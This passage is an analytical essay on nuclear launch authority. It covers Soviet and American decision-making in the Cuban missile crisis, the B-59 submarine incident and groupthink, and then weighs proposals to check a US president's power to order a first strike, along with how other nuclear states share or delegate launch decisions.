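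Dissent had more effect on the night of 22 October, when the Presidium met before Kennedy's speech, fearing that he would announce an invasion. According to the National Security Archive's *Session of 22-23 October 1962* (2022), Khrushchev said the aim had been to intimidate the United States, not to start a war. The group discussed letting Soviet troops in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against a landing while holding back the longer-range missiles until further orders. Defence Minister Rodion Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, because an early instruction might give the Americans grounds to use nuclear weapons themselves.

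Kennedy then announced a blockade instead of an invasion, and the Presidium ordered the ships that had not yet reached Cuba to turn back. Fursenko (2006), in *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, credits Mikoyan with a critical part in that night's decisions, in a system that discouraged disagreement. The surviving notes are too brief to show exactly who persuaded whom, but they show that a few hours' delay let the leaders respond to Kennedy's actual announcement rather than the one they had feared.

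*As Seen by the US*, from JFK: The Last Speech, recounts that Khrushchev had decided to remove at least some of the missiles by the time the Presidium met on 25 October. The United States had raised its forces' alert level to one step below open war, and he believed fighting was imminent. He announced the withdrawal by radio on 28 October. Castro, whose agreement he had needed to send the missiles, learned of the decision from the news.

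Castro was furious and might well have refused his consent if Khrushchev had asked for it. Like Kennedy, Khrushchev ended the crisis by making a concession without consulting an ally who would have opposed it. His power to act almost alone had also helped to cause the crisis, so defenders of sole authority who cite his retreat must also take into account his gamble in placing missiles in Cuba.

### Submarine B-59

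While the two leaders were looking for a way out, a Soviet submarine captain may have come close to starting a nuclear war. Four diesel submarines had left their base near Murmansk on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo that American commanders did not know about. On 27 October American ships tracked one of the four, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal that it should surface, a method Kennedy and his advisers had discussed a few days earlier. The charges were about as powerful as hand grenades, but Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, said they felt like sledgehammers on a metal barrel.

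The witnesses disagree about what happened next. In Orlov's version, told in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while still under water and shouted that they would blast the Americans even if they themselves died. He then calmed down, consulted Vasili Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and happened to be travelling on B-59.

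Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, gave a different account in a 2012 interview published by the National Security Archive (2022). He said B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries when American planes flew low overhead with searchlights and fired their guns nearby. Savitsky thought war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, realised the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. Nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

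Arkhipov described the planes, the gunfire and the dazzling lights at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He said the captain could have dived by instinct and then believed he was at war, but that within a couple of minutes it became clear the planes were firing past the submarine. He did not mention any nuclear order or his own part. He was angry that a journalist had published the story, which he saw as an attack on the Soviet armed forces, so he had reason to play down the danger.

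Nobody else who has described the exchange on the conning tower witnessed it. Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov was below deck. Savitsky had died before the story came out, and the commanders' report to Moscow after the voyage mentioned no such incident on B-59. The accounts agree enough to show that Savitsky was under great strain and probably spoke of using the torpedo. It is much less certain that the crew would have fired it.

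Accounts also differ on whose consent Savitsky needed. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) claims that the consent of the captain and the political officer would normally have been enough, that Maslennikov agreed to fire, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he was aboard. A later article in the same magazine, *How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, says the rules required the officers to agree unanimously and Arkhipov refused. A National Security Archive summary, quoted by Daily Kos (2003), says instead that orders allowed the crew to use the torpedo if an attack had made a hole in the hull.

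Each possibility supports a different lesson. If two signatures were enough and Maslennikov had already agreed, a two-person rule failed and the ship was saved because Arkhipov happened to be aboard. If the rule required three signatures, it worked. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov saw something Savitsky had missed and told him in time, without any formal refusal. B-59 would then show the value of a second observer with better information, whatever the rules about signatures. Arkhipov's rank must have helped too, since a junior officer might have found it harder to call back a panicking captain.

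### Janis and groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis used Kennedy's two Cuban crises to explain why capable groups make bad decisions. In April 1961 Kennedy approved a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, which failed within days. In *Groupthink*, Janis begins from Kennedy's own question about how they could have been so stupid. He rejects stupidity as the reason, since the planners were among the most talented people ever to serve in an American government, and instead blames "groupthink", in which members of a close group unknowingly adjust their opinions to its consensus and stop testing the plan.

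Janis developed the idea by comparing failures with successes. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, lists four of the failures: the Bay of Pigs, the lack of preparation for Pearl Harbor, and the escalations of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. The successes were the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Europe after 1945, and the missile crisis. The two Cuban cases make an attractive comparison because the president and many of his advisers were the same. Kennedy said the advice in 1961 had been unanimous and wrong, whereas in 1962 his advisers were divided for days.

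Drawing on these cases, Janis suggested that a leader should ask every member to criticise the plan, accept criticism of his own ideas and avoid revealing his preference, according to a summary by Western Oregon University. He offered these suggestions only as hypotheses, since he had no research showing that they worked.

The tapes, most of which became public after Janis wrote, only partly fit his account. Kennedy announced his preference at the first meeting, which broke one of the rules the crisis was supposed to illustrate. He did leave the advisers to meet without him on 17 October, which may have freed them to disagree. But the transcript from the evening before shows more ordinary reasons for his absence. He had a campaign trip to Connecticut, and Bundy feared that more White House meetings would attract attention.

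The group also hardly discussed leaving the missiles in place, mainly because Kennedy had publicly promised not to allow them. Yet when Bundy asked how far the missiles changed the strategic balance, McNamara replied, "Not at all," and Kennedy half agreed, saying that the Soviet Union could already blow up the United States. Insisting on the missiles' removal may have been right, but the group reached that judgement more by shared conviction than by argument. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, applies the theory to the case that Janis had used as a contrast to groupthink.

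Historical evidence has also weakened the other half of the comparison. Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, found that much of the material released since Janis wrote, including declassified documents and participants' memoirs, does not support Janis's account of either decision. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) also attributes the failure to the group itself but proposes a different mechanism, a "runaway norm" that escalates within it.

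Janis's comparison is also weak because he sorted his cases partly by how they turned out. If Savitsky had fired his torpedo, psychologists might now study the ExComm meetings as a fiasco, even though the discussions would have been the same. To test whether open disagreement improves decisions, a researcher would need to rate how groups deliberated in far more than six cases, without knowing the results. The committee experiments described earlier are better evidence on that question.

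### If the group had voted on the first day

Because Kennedy recorded the meetings of 16 October, we can make a reasonable guess at how a vote would have gone.

| Adviser | View on 16 October |
|---|---|
| Kennedy | Bomb the missile sites, and prepare for more |
| Taylor | Bomb every weapon that could hit the United States, after more photography |
| Johnson, the vice president | "Take it out", if the commanders agreed |
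| Dillon | Strike quickly and without warning |
| Bundy | Favoured a small strike, but wanted a political plan too |
| Robert Kennedy | Warned of deaths and reprisals, then wondered about getting a war over with |
| McNamara | Strike only before the missiles were ready, and by evening study a blockade |
| Rusk | Strike, or warn allies and Khrushchev first |
| Stevenson, who was not at the recorded meetings | Try for a peaceful solution first |

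Some kind of air strike would probably have won a majority, but it is harder to say which kind. The Joint Chiefs wanted a large strike and preferred no strike to a small one, so they might have joined the doves to defeat the small strike that Kennedy and Bundy favoured. The outcome could have depended on the order in which the options came to a vote. A unanimity rule would probably have blocked an attack that day, since Stevenson would have opposed it and Rusk and McNamara had serious doubts.

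This guess has limits. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) warns that all written transcripts are "imperfect abstracts" of speech, and scholars have corrected the published versions several times. More importantly, the advisers knew Kennedy would decide, and people may suggest an idea they would not vote for if their vote could start a war. Kennedy also knew about the tape recorder, and his brother may have known too.

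Even if the group had voted for an air strike on Tuesday, it could have abandoned the plan on Thursday. McNamara told the group that the air force could not strike the missiles before Saturday 20 October and that Kennedy could wait until 24 hours beforehand to decide. Early voting would have been dangerous mainly if it had made people defend their first opinions, as Hamilton thought colleagues did once they had objected openly.

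The consequences of an air strike are much harder to judge. McNamara thought it almost certain that the Soviet Union would respond with force somewhere. The advisers also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which the Presidium later discussed using against a landing. An air strike followed by an invasion could therefore have led to nuclear war. But Khrushchev told the Presidium that he did not want a war, and he might have accepted a small strike, as Dillon hoped. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely he was to do so, or how an officer in Cuba would have acted if bombing had cut off his contact with Moscow.

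The blockade was dangerous too. American ships were hunting B-59 because of it, and Savitsky might have fired without an order from Moscow. Any fair comparison with an air strike has to count that risk, which may have been large even though the crisis ended peacefully. The air strike still looks more dangerous, because it would have killed Soviet soldiers at once, whereas Kennedy and Khrushchev could tighten, relax or end the confrontation at sea as they learned more.

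## Checks on a president who wants to strike first

Kennedy chose to take nearly a week to decide what to do about Cuba; no rule required it. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons when nobody has attacked is just as free to consult or not. The main modern argument for sole authority is that a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. That argument hardly applies to a first strike, because the president could consult for a week and lose little except surprise. The president can still order a first strike alone, and the main checks are the people who would have to carry out the order and the law on which orders they must refuse.

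### An order out of the blue

If a president called the Pentagon's command centre and ordered a launch when no attack was under way, the officers would follow the same steps as for retaliation, but without a deadline. General Robert Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that they would probably question the president and bring in senior officials. Feaver likewise told the Senate in 2017 that the president would need many people's cooperation, and that their questions would slow the process.

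Kehler said that before joining the call, he would have asked his operations centre why the president was waking him about nuclear weapons. He would then have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If not, he would have wanted to talk to the president before going any further. He could not imagine officers answering an illegal order with "You got it, boss", though he accepted that it was possible in theory. Greg Weaver, the former nuclear planner, agreed that a president could not lawfully go "nuts on any given Thursday" and order a strike.

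Both men know the system well, but they are predicting how officers would behave in a situation that, as far as anyone knows, has never arisen. The prediction is plausible because an officer with no deadline has good reason to ask questions. It is harder to predict what officers would do if the president answered badly and repeated the order. The check also exists only because a launch requires many people, so automating their jobs would remove it.

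### What an officer may refuse

American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be necessary for a military purpose and must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. The expected harm to civilians must also be proportionate to the military gain. An officer must refuse an order that clearly fails these tests, but cannot lawfully refuse one merely because it seems foolish.

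Whether a strike is necessary depends on what the president wants to achieve and whether anything less would achieve it. The launch crews see only the coded order and know neither, so the senior officers who deal with the president have to judge whether the strike is legal.

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark notes in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* that lawyers advise on nuclear missions from the planning stage onwards. An officer may therefore find it hard to call a prepared plan illegal, even though nobody could have known in advance whether it would be necessary on a particular day. Knight-Boyle expects government lawyers to give their opinions on the day too, but the order only has to satisfy the officers, who are not lawyers. Courts could rule on the strike only after it had happened.

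A president with plenty of time can also replace people who refuse. In October 1973, Nixon wanted to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line fired the prosecutor that same evening. If each official independently has a 50% chance of refusing, a president who can ask three in turn will find a willing one 87.5% of the time. The most compliant of the three then determines the outcome, much as the most optimistic person does in the unilateralist's curse.

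### Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

Senior officials have twice tried to add a check of their own. In 1974 Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, became so worried by the president's erratic behaviour that he told military officials to seek approval from him or the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. Whitlark considers the legal authority for such interventions questionable. Nixon resigned that August without having ordered a launch.

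General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had similar worries about President Trump after the 2020 election, and especially after Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He advised officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from the president. He also called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack.

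Schlesinger's instruction went further than Milley's. Schlesinger wanted officers to wait for someone else's approval, which would have replaced sole authority with joint authority without any change in the law. Milley asked to be called, which fits the role in the "chain of communication" that he later described to Congress. But Knight-Boyle points out that officers in the launch chain had no duty to follow either instruction, and that neither man could necessarily have stopped an order after hearing of it.

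Schlesinger's check could also have delayed the response to a real attack. If Soviet missiles had been approaching in 1974, an officer who followed his instruction would have spent part of the half hour looking for him or Kissinger. In these cases, subordinates invented workarounds because there were no formal restrictions on the president, though Feaver warned that restrictions can lead to workarounds too. Both men may have misjudged the danger, but their actions show that people close to a president can doubt his judgement enough to improvise, which is a reason to settle the rules in advance.

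### Erratic conduct during a war

Weaver told Knight-Boyle that he was not very worried about a president going mad in peacetime, but that there was little protection against one who was "erratic in a war". In wartime a president has wide latitude to use force as commander-in-chief, and more strikes can pass the legal tests. In Weaver's example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million American civilians. The president would have to show that the strike would save that many, but only to the people asked to carry it out.

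The 2026 war with Iran shows how such checks could matter. SAN's *Trump’s ‘Epic Fury’ triggers legal questions around executive authority* reports that Trump began the war without congressional approval. The first American and Israeli strikes came on 28 February. On the morning of 7 April, Trump wrote on social media that "a whole civilization will die tonight", hours before an 8 p.m. deadline he had set for a deal. *Is Trump Asking Troops to Commit War Crimes?* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that he had promised to bomb Iran's bridges and power plants if it refused.

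The post did not mention nuclear weapons, but *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (von Hippel and Mousavian, 2026) called it a barely veiled threat of a massive nuclear attack on Iran's cities. Trump's promise to bomb bridges and power plants suggests he may have meant conventional bombing. The White House did not clarify what he meant. When reporters asked a spokeswoman about the phrase, she told them to refer to the post, according to former congressman Adam Kinzinger in *A Whole Civilization Will Die Tonight*.

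Some Democrats in Congress called for impeachment or for the cabinet to invoke the 25th Amendment, which allows the removal of a president who is unable to do the job. Talking Points Memo's *This Is What We Were Talking About* reports that Senator Elissa Slotkin reminded troops of their duty to refuse illegal orders. That duty would have been hard to apply even to conventional bombing. A bridge that carries missiles can be a lawful target, but it is probably unlawful to attack all of a country's bridges as a category. So officers might have had to judge the targets one by one, with less than a day to do it.

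The 25th Amendment lets the vice president take over at once, but only if the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare the president unable to serve. If the president objects and they insist, Congress has 21 days to decide, and keeping the president out of power takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump changed his mind on 7 April before anyone had used the amendment, so the episode does not show whether it would have worked.

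A more dramatic story from that month is unverified, and the White House says it is false. Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, claimed on a podcast that Trump had tried to use the nuclear codes during a White House meeting and that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had stopped him. IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?* notes that no official source has confirmed the story and that Newsweek found no corroborating evidence. The story is not evidence that Trump attempted a launch or that a general can prevent one, and the chairman has no formal veto.

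### Congress and the threats that followed

Congress had little success in controlling the Iran war. On 1 May, Trump said that the legal deadline for Congress to approve it did not apply because hostilities had "terminated", but he also made clear that the war might be far from over (PBS News, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, 2026). In June, both houses voted to order American troops out, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48. The resolution did not have the force of law, and the war continued (The Steady State and Curlee, *Hold Fast*, 2026).

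Trump kept making threats that could be taken as nuclear. On 8 June he spoke of "the ultimate alternative, hopefully never to be used again", and in September he asked at the United Nations whether he should "annihilate the Islamic Republic". But Al-Monitor's *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026) reports that on 15 October he said he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war. Two weeks later, more than 200 civil society groups asked Congress to make clear that it did not authorise nuclear use. According to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*, they put little trust in one reassurance after so many threats and changes of policy.

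On 1 November the commentator Tucker Carlson claimed, without providing evidence, that the administration might be days from a nuclear strike on Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The White House replied that he had no insight into its military planning. *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) described any nuclear strike as very unlikely. On 26 November, Trump said he would "absolutely hit" the site if he resumed military action, though the United States had seen no real activity there. He did not say he would use a nuclear weapon. Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to mediate, according to *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (Rai, 2026).

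Pickaxe Mountain is a useful test of Weaver's worry, even if nobody planned a nuclear strike on it. Cook cites estimates that its core may lie 100 metres underground, perhaps too deep for the largest conventional bombs. If an officer asked Kehler's questions, the president could therefore answer that preventing an Iranian bomb was a vital interest, that the target was military and that only a nuclear weapon could reach it.

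An officer could still object that the danger to civilians might make the strike unlawful. Ryan Costello of the National Iranian American Council warned that fallout could travel hundreds of miles and that the surrounding province has more than 5 million people, according to Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack*. But officers would have to estimate the fallout and weigh it against the military gain, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about the result. Such an order would therefore be much harder to refuse than an order to destroy a city for no military purpose.

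Smaller nuclear weapons could make refusal harder still, because they would usually kill fewer civilians. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, testified that the Pentagon was giving the president more nuclear options to deter or respond to a nuclear contingency (Klippenstein 2026, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*). Supporters of limited options argue that an enemy might not believe a threat to answer a small attack with a huge one. Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley objected in a letter of 24 November that leaders may see low-yield weapons as more usable (Defense Daily, *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*).

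### Four proposals for a formal check

In 1972, Senator William Fulbright proposed prohibiting the president from using nuclear weapons unless Congress had declared war. The table compares four more recent proposals, and its delays are rough estimates.

| Proposal | What it requires | Likely delay | Constitutional difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu | Congress must declare war and expressly authorise a first strike | Days or longer | It may limit the commander-in-chief during a war |
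| Peters | The defence secretary must certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal | Minutes to hours | An unelected official could block the president |
| Betts and Waxman | The defence secretary must certify that the order is genuine, and the attorney general that it is legal, except under enemy attack | Minutes to hours, or longer if either is hard to reach | Two unelected officials could each block the president |
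| Moniz and Nunn | Better procedures for consulting advisers and briefing Congress | Little, if most of it happens in advance | Slight, as long as the president keeps the decision |

The first three proposals reduce wrongful action but increase the risk of missed action. Consultation could reduce both errors, but only if the president listens, since good advice may show that a threat is real or that it is false.

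Senator Markey and Representative Ted Lieu argue that using nuclear weapons first is clearly an act of war, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Their bill would prohibit federal spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. In *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, Sirota argues that the bill would help officers refuse an order that came without proof of authorisation. This may be the bill's greatest strength, because officers could check whether Congress had voted instead of having to decide whether millions of deaths were proportionate.

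The bill would also let Congress block a nuclear first strike by doing nothing, because the president would need majorities in favour of one. In June 2026, by contrast, narrow majorities in both houses could not stop a war that the president wanted to continue. The bill would come close to a complete ban on first use, because Congress has not declared war since the Second World War. Congress can move fast when the country is under attack, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, but members might take far longer to decide on a first strike.

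The bill counts a nuclear strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed that there "has been" a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. On a strict reading, the bill would also prevent launch on warning, since missiles still in the air might not meet that test, and even retaliation would need both officials' confirmation. That would reduce the danger from false alarms, but it could block a response if an attack killed either official. The drafters could fix this by naming substitutes.

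Knight-Boyle doubts that the line between first use and retaliation will always be clear, and thinks limiting the president's use of forces during a war could raise serious constitutional problems. The bill has little support for now. In 2019 it had 82 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, according to Whitlark. The January 2025 version had 26 in the House and 7 in the Senate, and had received no hearings when Common Dreams published *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. If the bill passed, a president could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

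Representative Scott Peters would make the defence secretary solely responsible for checking a president's order to strike first. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, both professors at Columbia University, would divide that responsibility between the defence secretary and the attorney general, but this adds less protection than it seems to. The defence secretary would certify only that the order came from the president. If an erratic president did give the order, the secretary could truthfully certify it, leaving the attorney general as the only check on its content.

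Under both plans, officials would judge only whether a strike is legal, so they might not stop a reckless strike on a military target. The president also appoints these officials and can dismiss them, as Nixon's search for someone to remove the prosecutor shows. The plans would still be better than the improvised checks of 1974 and 2021. Betts and Waxman think military disobedience is an unreliable check without clear legal backing, and a certification rule would supply that backing. It would also make a named official responsible, which Hamilton thought essential.

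Betts and Waxman's exception for "conditions of enemy attack" is meant to allow fast retaliation. But American troops were still being killed and wounded months after the June votes, so a president could have claimed that the exception applied for much of the Iran war. It could then remove the check in wartime, when Weaver thinks the check is most needed. Limiting the exception to nuclear attacks would largely solve this problem.

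Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn want better planning and consultation within the government, and procedures for briefing Congress. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Releases New Legal Analysis*, they also favour changes in nuclear forces and policy that would give leaders in Washington and Moscow more time to decide. These reforms would do much more to help a hurried or badly informed president who wanted to decide well than to restrain one who had already decided to strike and did not want advice. Knight-Boyle adds that a new administration could easily reverse procedures adopted without legislation.

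### Deterrence and the psychology of the president

Whitlark opposes requiring anyone besides the president to approve a launch, because one person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress, who might leak plans or argue for too long. If enemies doubted that the United States would use its weapons when needed, they might try to exploit the delay. Allies who rely on American protection might also lose confidence and build their own nuclear weapons.

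Her concern about speed applies much more strongly to retaliation than to first use. Speed would matter for a first strike if an enemy were about to launch and the president hoped to destroy its missiles on the ground. A public debate in Congress could then give the enemy time to launch and destroy a city. But the president would be relying on intelligence, and if it were wrong, the strike would start the war it was supposed to prevent. A second opinion is especially valuable in that situation, though a few officials could give one more quickly and secretly than Congress.

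Her point about allies is harder to answer. The United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first if an enemy invades an ally with conventional forces. Requiring a vote in Congress would make that threat less credible, because an invader might gamble that Congress would refuse. This concern hardly applies to Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and cannot conquer an American ally in Europe or Asia. But a law written with Iran in mind would also apply to a war with Russia or China. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, answered that "hard cases make bad law" when senators asked him whether a policy could limit the president without weakening deterrence.

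Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump shows many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to unwise and indefensible nuclear use, and that the Iran war should alert civilian and military leaders to the danger. If they are right, a system that makes the president's threats more credible also makes it easier to carry out a threat made in anger.

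Slovic earlier studied "psychic numbing", the tendency for people's concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. Sagan and Valentino's survey fits this pattern, since raising the expected Iranian deaths twentyfold reduced support for a nuclear strike only slightly. Numbing affects ordinary people, not just unusual leaders, which is a reason to put a check on every president.

The argument about Trump in particular is less certain. It uses his public conduct to predict how he would make one exceptional decision, and people may make threats they don't intend to carry out. He withdrew his threat of 7 April within a day, as a bluffing negotiator would, but an impulsive person might do the same. Nixon deliberately tried to make enemies think he was capable of anything. Neither the public nor the enemy can easily tell a bluff from a real intention before the deadline passes.

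A rule that applied to every president would not require diagnosing any of them. In the earlier example of ten leaders, one reckless leader accounted for nearly all the risk, so a check could do most of its good under one president, even if nobody had identified that president in advance. But any loss of deterrence would continue under all ten. Nobody has measured that loss, but it is probably small for a first strike on a country without nuclear weapons, because enemies would still expect the United States to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

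Whitlark would rather prepare presidents better. Even Kennedy, who had thought deeply about nuclear weapons, was shocked to learn that one Soviet missile landing near a city could kill 600,000 people. She suggests teaching leaders about past nuclear decisions and having them practise making such decisions, though she admits that politicians may avoid exercises if news of a poor performance could leak. She also wants the defence secretary and attorney general to discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime. These are sensible ideas that would do little to weaken deterrence, but an erratic president could skip the training and ignore what Congress had said.

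Whitlark relies on the 25th Amendment for that case, and for cases where a president gives a clearly illegal order. Officials might have time to use it while a president argued with reluctant generals. But if the generals obeyed, the missiles could be in the air before the vice president had contacted half the cabinet.

Congress could require someone else's consent to start a nuclear war and still leave the president free to retaliate alone. Knight-Boyle concludes that nobody has yet found an alternative to sole authority with acceptable drawbacks, and that only abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the danger. That is too pessimistic about first use, because many of the drawbacks she lists, such as a slower response to an attack or an official who cannot be reached, matter far more when missiles are already on their way.

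## Sharing or delegating the launch decision

Several nuclear-armed states have rules that involve more than one person in a launch, so they offer some evidence on the reforms that American critics of sole authority want. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) compares all nine nuclear-armed states on who may order a launch, how the order reaches the forces and who takes over if the leader dies. Many of the details are secret, and no government has used these procedures in a nuclear war.

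Lewis and Tertrais put the United States, France and Russia in a "presidential" group, where one elected person holds the authority. In their "parliamentary" group (Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel), they think more than one person would really make the decision, even where the law assigns it to one. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, however, argues that practically every nuclear-armed state concentrates the decision in a single leader. They can disagree partly because formal rules often differ from likely practice.

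| State | Formal rule | What is known of practice |
|---|---|---|
| France | The president decides and need not consult anyone | A general on the president's staff reportedly enters his own code to confirm the order |
| Britain | Only the prime minister can authorise use | Senior ministers would probably discuss it if there were time |
| Russia | The president decides | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help prepare the authorisation, but it is unclear whether either could block it |
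| China | The Central Military Commission commands the nuclear forces | Xi Jinping, its chairman, would probably decide alone, perhaps after consulting party leaders |
| India | A council of ministers authorises use, but the final decision is the prime minister's | The order may have to pass through the national security adviser |
| Pakistan | A committee of ministers and commanders decides, with the prime minister in the chair | The army probably has the most influence |
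| North Korea | Only the supreme leader can give the final order | Senior commanders might advise him, but no rule is known to require a second person |

### Confirming an order and consenting to it

The French general's code appears to confirm only that the order came from the president, so the general could not properly withhold it just because he thought the order was a bad idea. France also has a separate "security chain", which usually includes a special gendarmerie unit, to verify that the forces carry out exactly what the president ordered. Both protect against an impostor or a rogue officer, but nobody in either role has a known right to overrule the president.

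In Britain, one civilian and one military official must be available to authenticate the prime minister's order. A historian has suggested that the chief of the defence staff must also agree and add his own codes, which would make the authority joint. Former officials told Lewis and Tertrais that the historian is wrong, so on their account the prime minister can decide alone.

In Russia, three leaders together prepare the authorisation for a nuclear launch. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote that in Soviet times the president and the defence minister sent separate codes, and the chief of the General Staff combined them and added a third. It is not publicly known whether Russia still uses this procedure, or whether the president's two subordinates may refuse. It is also unclear whether Dmitry Medvedev, as president, could have ordered a launch without the approval of Vladimir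 Putin, who was then his prime minister.

Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, but arrangements dating from 1967 reportedly require the prime minister and at least one other person, probably the defence minister, to take part in a launch decision. Israeli prime ministers have often also served as defence minister. In that case, one person could make the decision alone unless somebody else takes the second role.

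China and India have also relied on keeping warheads physically separate from missiles. One analyst believes that China's warheads and missiles have separate chains of command and need separate orders. In India, civilian scientists and defence researchers used to keep the warheads until the government ordered their release, though a 2017 military doctrine puts the nuclear forces command in control of them. Separation makes a hasty launch difficult whoever gives the order. It suits a country that is willing to retaliate slowly, but it is impossible on a missile submarine, which must carry its warheads on patrol. As both countries send more of these submarines to sea, they will lose some of this protection.

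Lewis and Tertrais found little evidence that adversaries regard the parliamentary systems as less credible. This is only weak evidence against Whitlark's worry that enemies would try to exploit a launch system that needed several people's approval. An adversary who believes that the British or Indian prime minister can decide alone would have no reason to doubt either country's response. Pakistan would be a better test, since its law gives the decision to a committee.

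### Pakistan's command since November 2025

Pakistan set up its National Command Authority in 2000. In 2019 it had nine members: the prime minister, four other ministers and four military chiefs. The authority adopted a principle of unanimity in 2003, but a general later said that a majority would be enough if the members could not agree. Lewis and Tertrais conclude that the armed forces would in effect decide because they hold a majority on the committee that handles nuclear use. By their own count, however, the committee has five civilians and at most five officers (four military chiefs and the head of the nuclear planning staff). The army may still dominate for other reasons, since it last took power in a coup in 1999.

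The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) records that the president signed the country's latest constitutional changes on 13 November 2025. The changes abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, head of all the armed forces as well, and created a commander for the nuclear forces. The prime minister chooses this commander from the army's generals on Munir's recommendation, according to Geo News' *PM appoints Gen Aamer Raza as Commander National Strategic Command* (2026), which reported the first appointment in July.

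The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026) reports that both houses of parliament then passed a bill to align the nuclear command law with the new posts. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026) gives Munir the seat that belonged to the abolished post of chairman, removes one seat and adds one for the new commander. The removed seat is presumably the army chief's old one, since Munir would otherwise hold two seats. That leaves nine members, five of them civilians, and the prime minister still chairs.

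The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons* claims that Munir now has total authority over the arsenal, while an article in Asia Times argues that the fundamentals have not changed. The law supports the second view, because nothing in the bill lets Munir order a launch alone. But Munir and a general he recommended now hold two of the four military votes, and officers under his authority hold the other two. If all four vote together, they need only one civilian for a majority.

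It would also be hard to remove Munir for refusing to go along with the civilians. According to *Pakistan Army*, published by the European Union's asylum agency, dismissing him would take a two-thirds majority in parliament. In most countries, the worry about joint authority is that the second person depends on the leader, but in Pakistan the prime minister may find it hard to refuse Munir.

The new bill also changes who can be delegated the committee's powers, an effect that has been less noticed. The 2010 law lets the prime minister, after consulting the committee, delegate those powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of the planning staff, who may pass them on to any employee. The bill replaces the chairman with the army chief wherever the law mentions him. A prime minister could therefore delegate nuclear powers to Munir after consulting the committee, without needing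 its approval.

### If the leader dies or is cut off

An enemy who fears retaliation has a reason to attack the people entitled to order it. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of killing or isolating any given official. If only one person can give the order and has no successor, retaliation fails 30% of the time. If three people must all agree, it fails 66% of the time, because losing any one of them prevents the order. If any of the three can act alone, it fails only 3% of the time. Requiring all three to agree gives the best protection against a false alarm but leaves retaliation most vulnerable to an attack on the leadership. These figures assume that the officials' fates are independent, which would not be true if all three were in the same building.

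The fear of decapitation can also cause a wrongful launch. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack, and believes that nobody could retaliate afterwards, has a strong reason to act on an uncertain warning. Arrangements that let a country retaliate without its leader may therefore make the leader more patient. We have to weigh that benefit against the new ways each arrangement could start a war by mistake.

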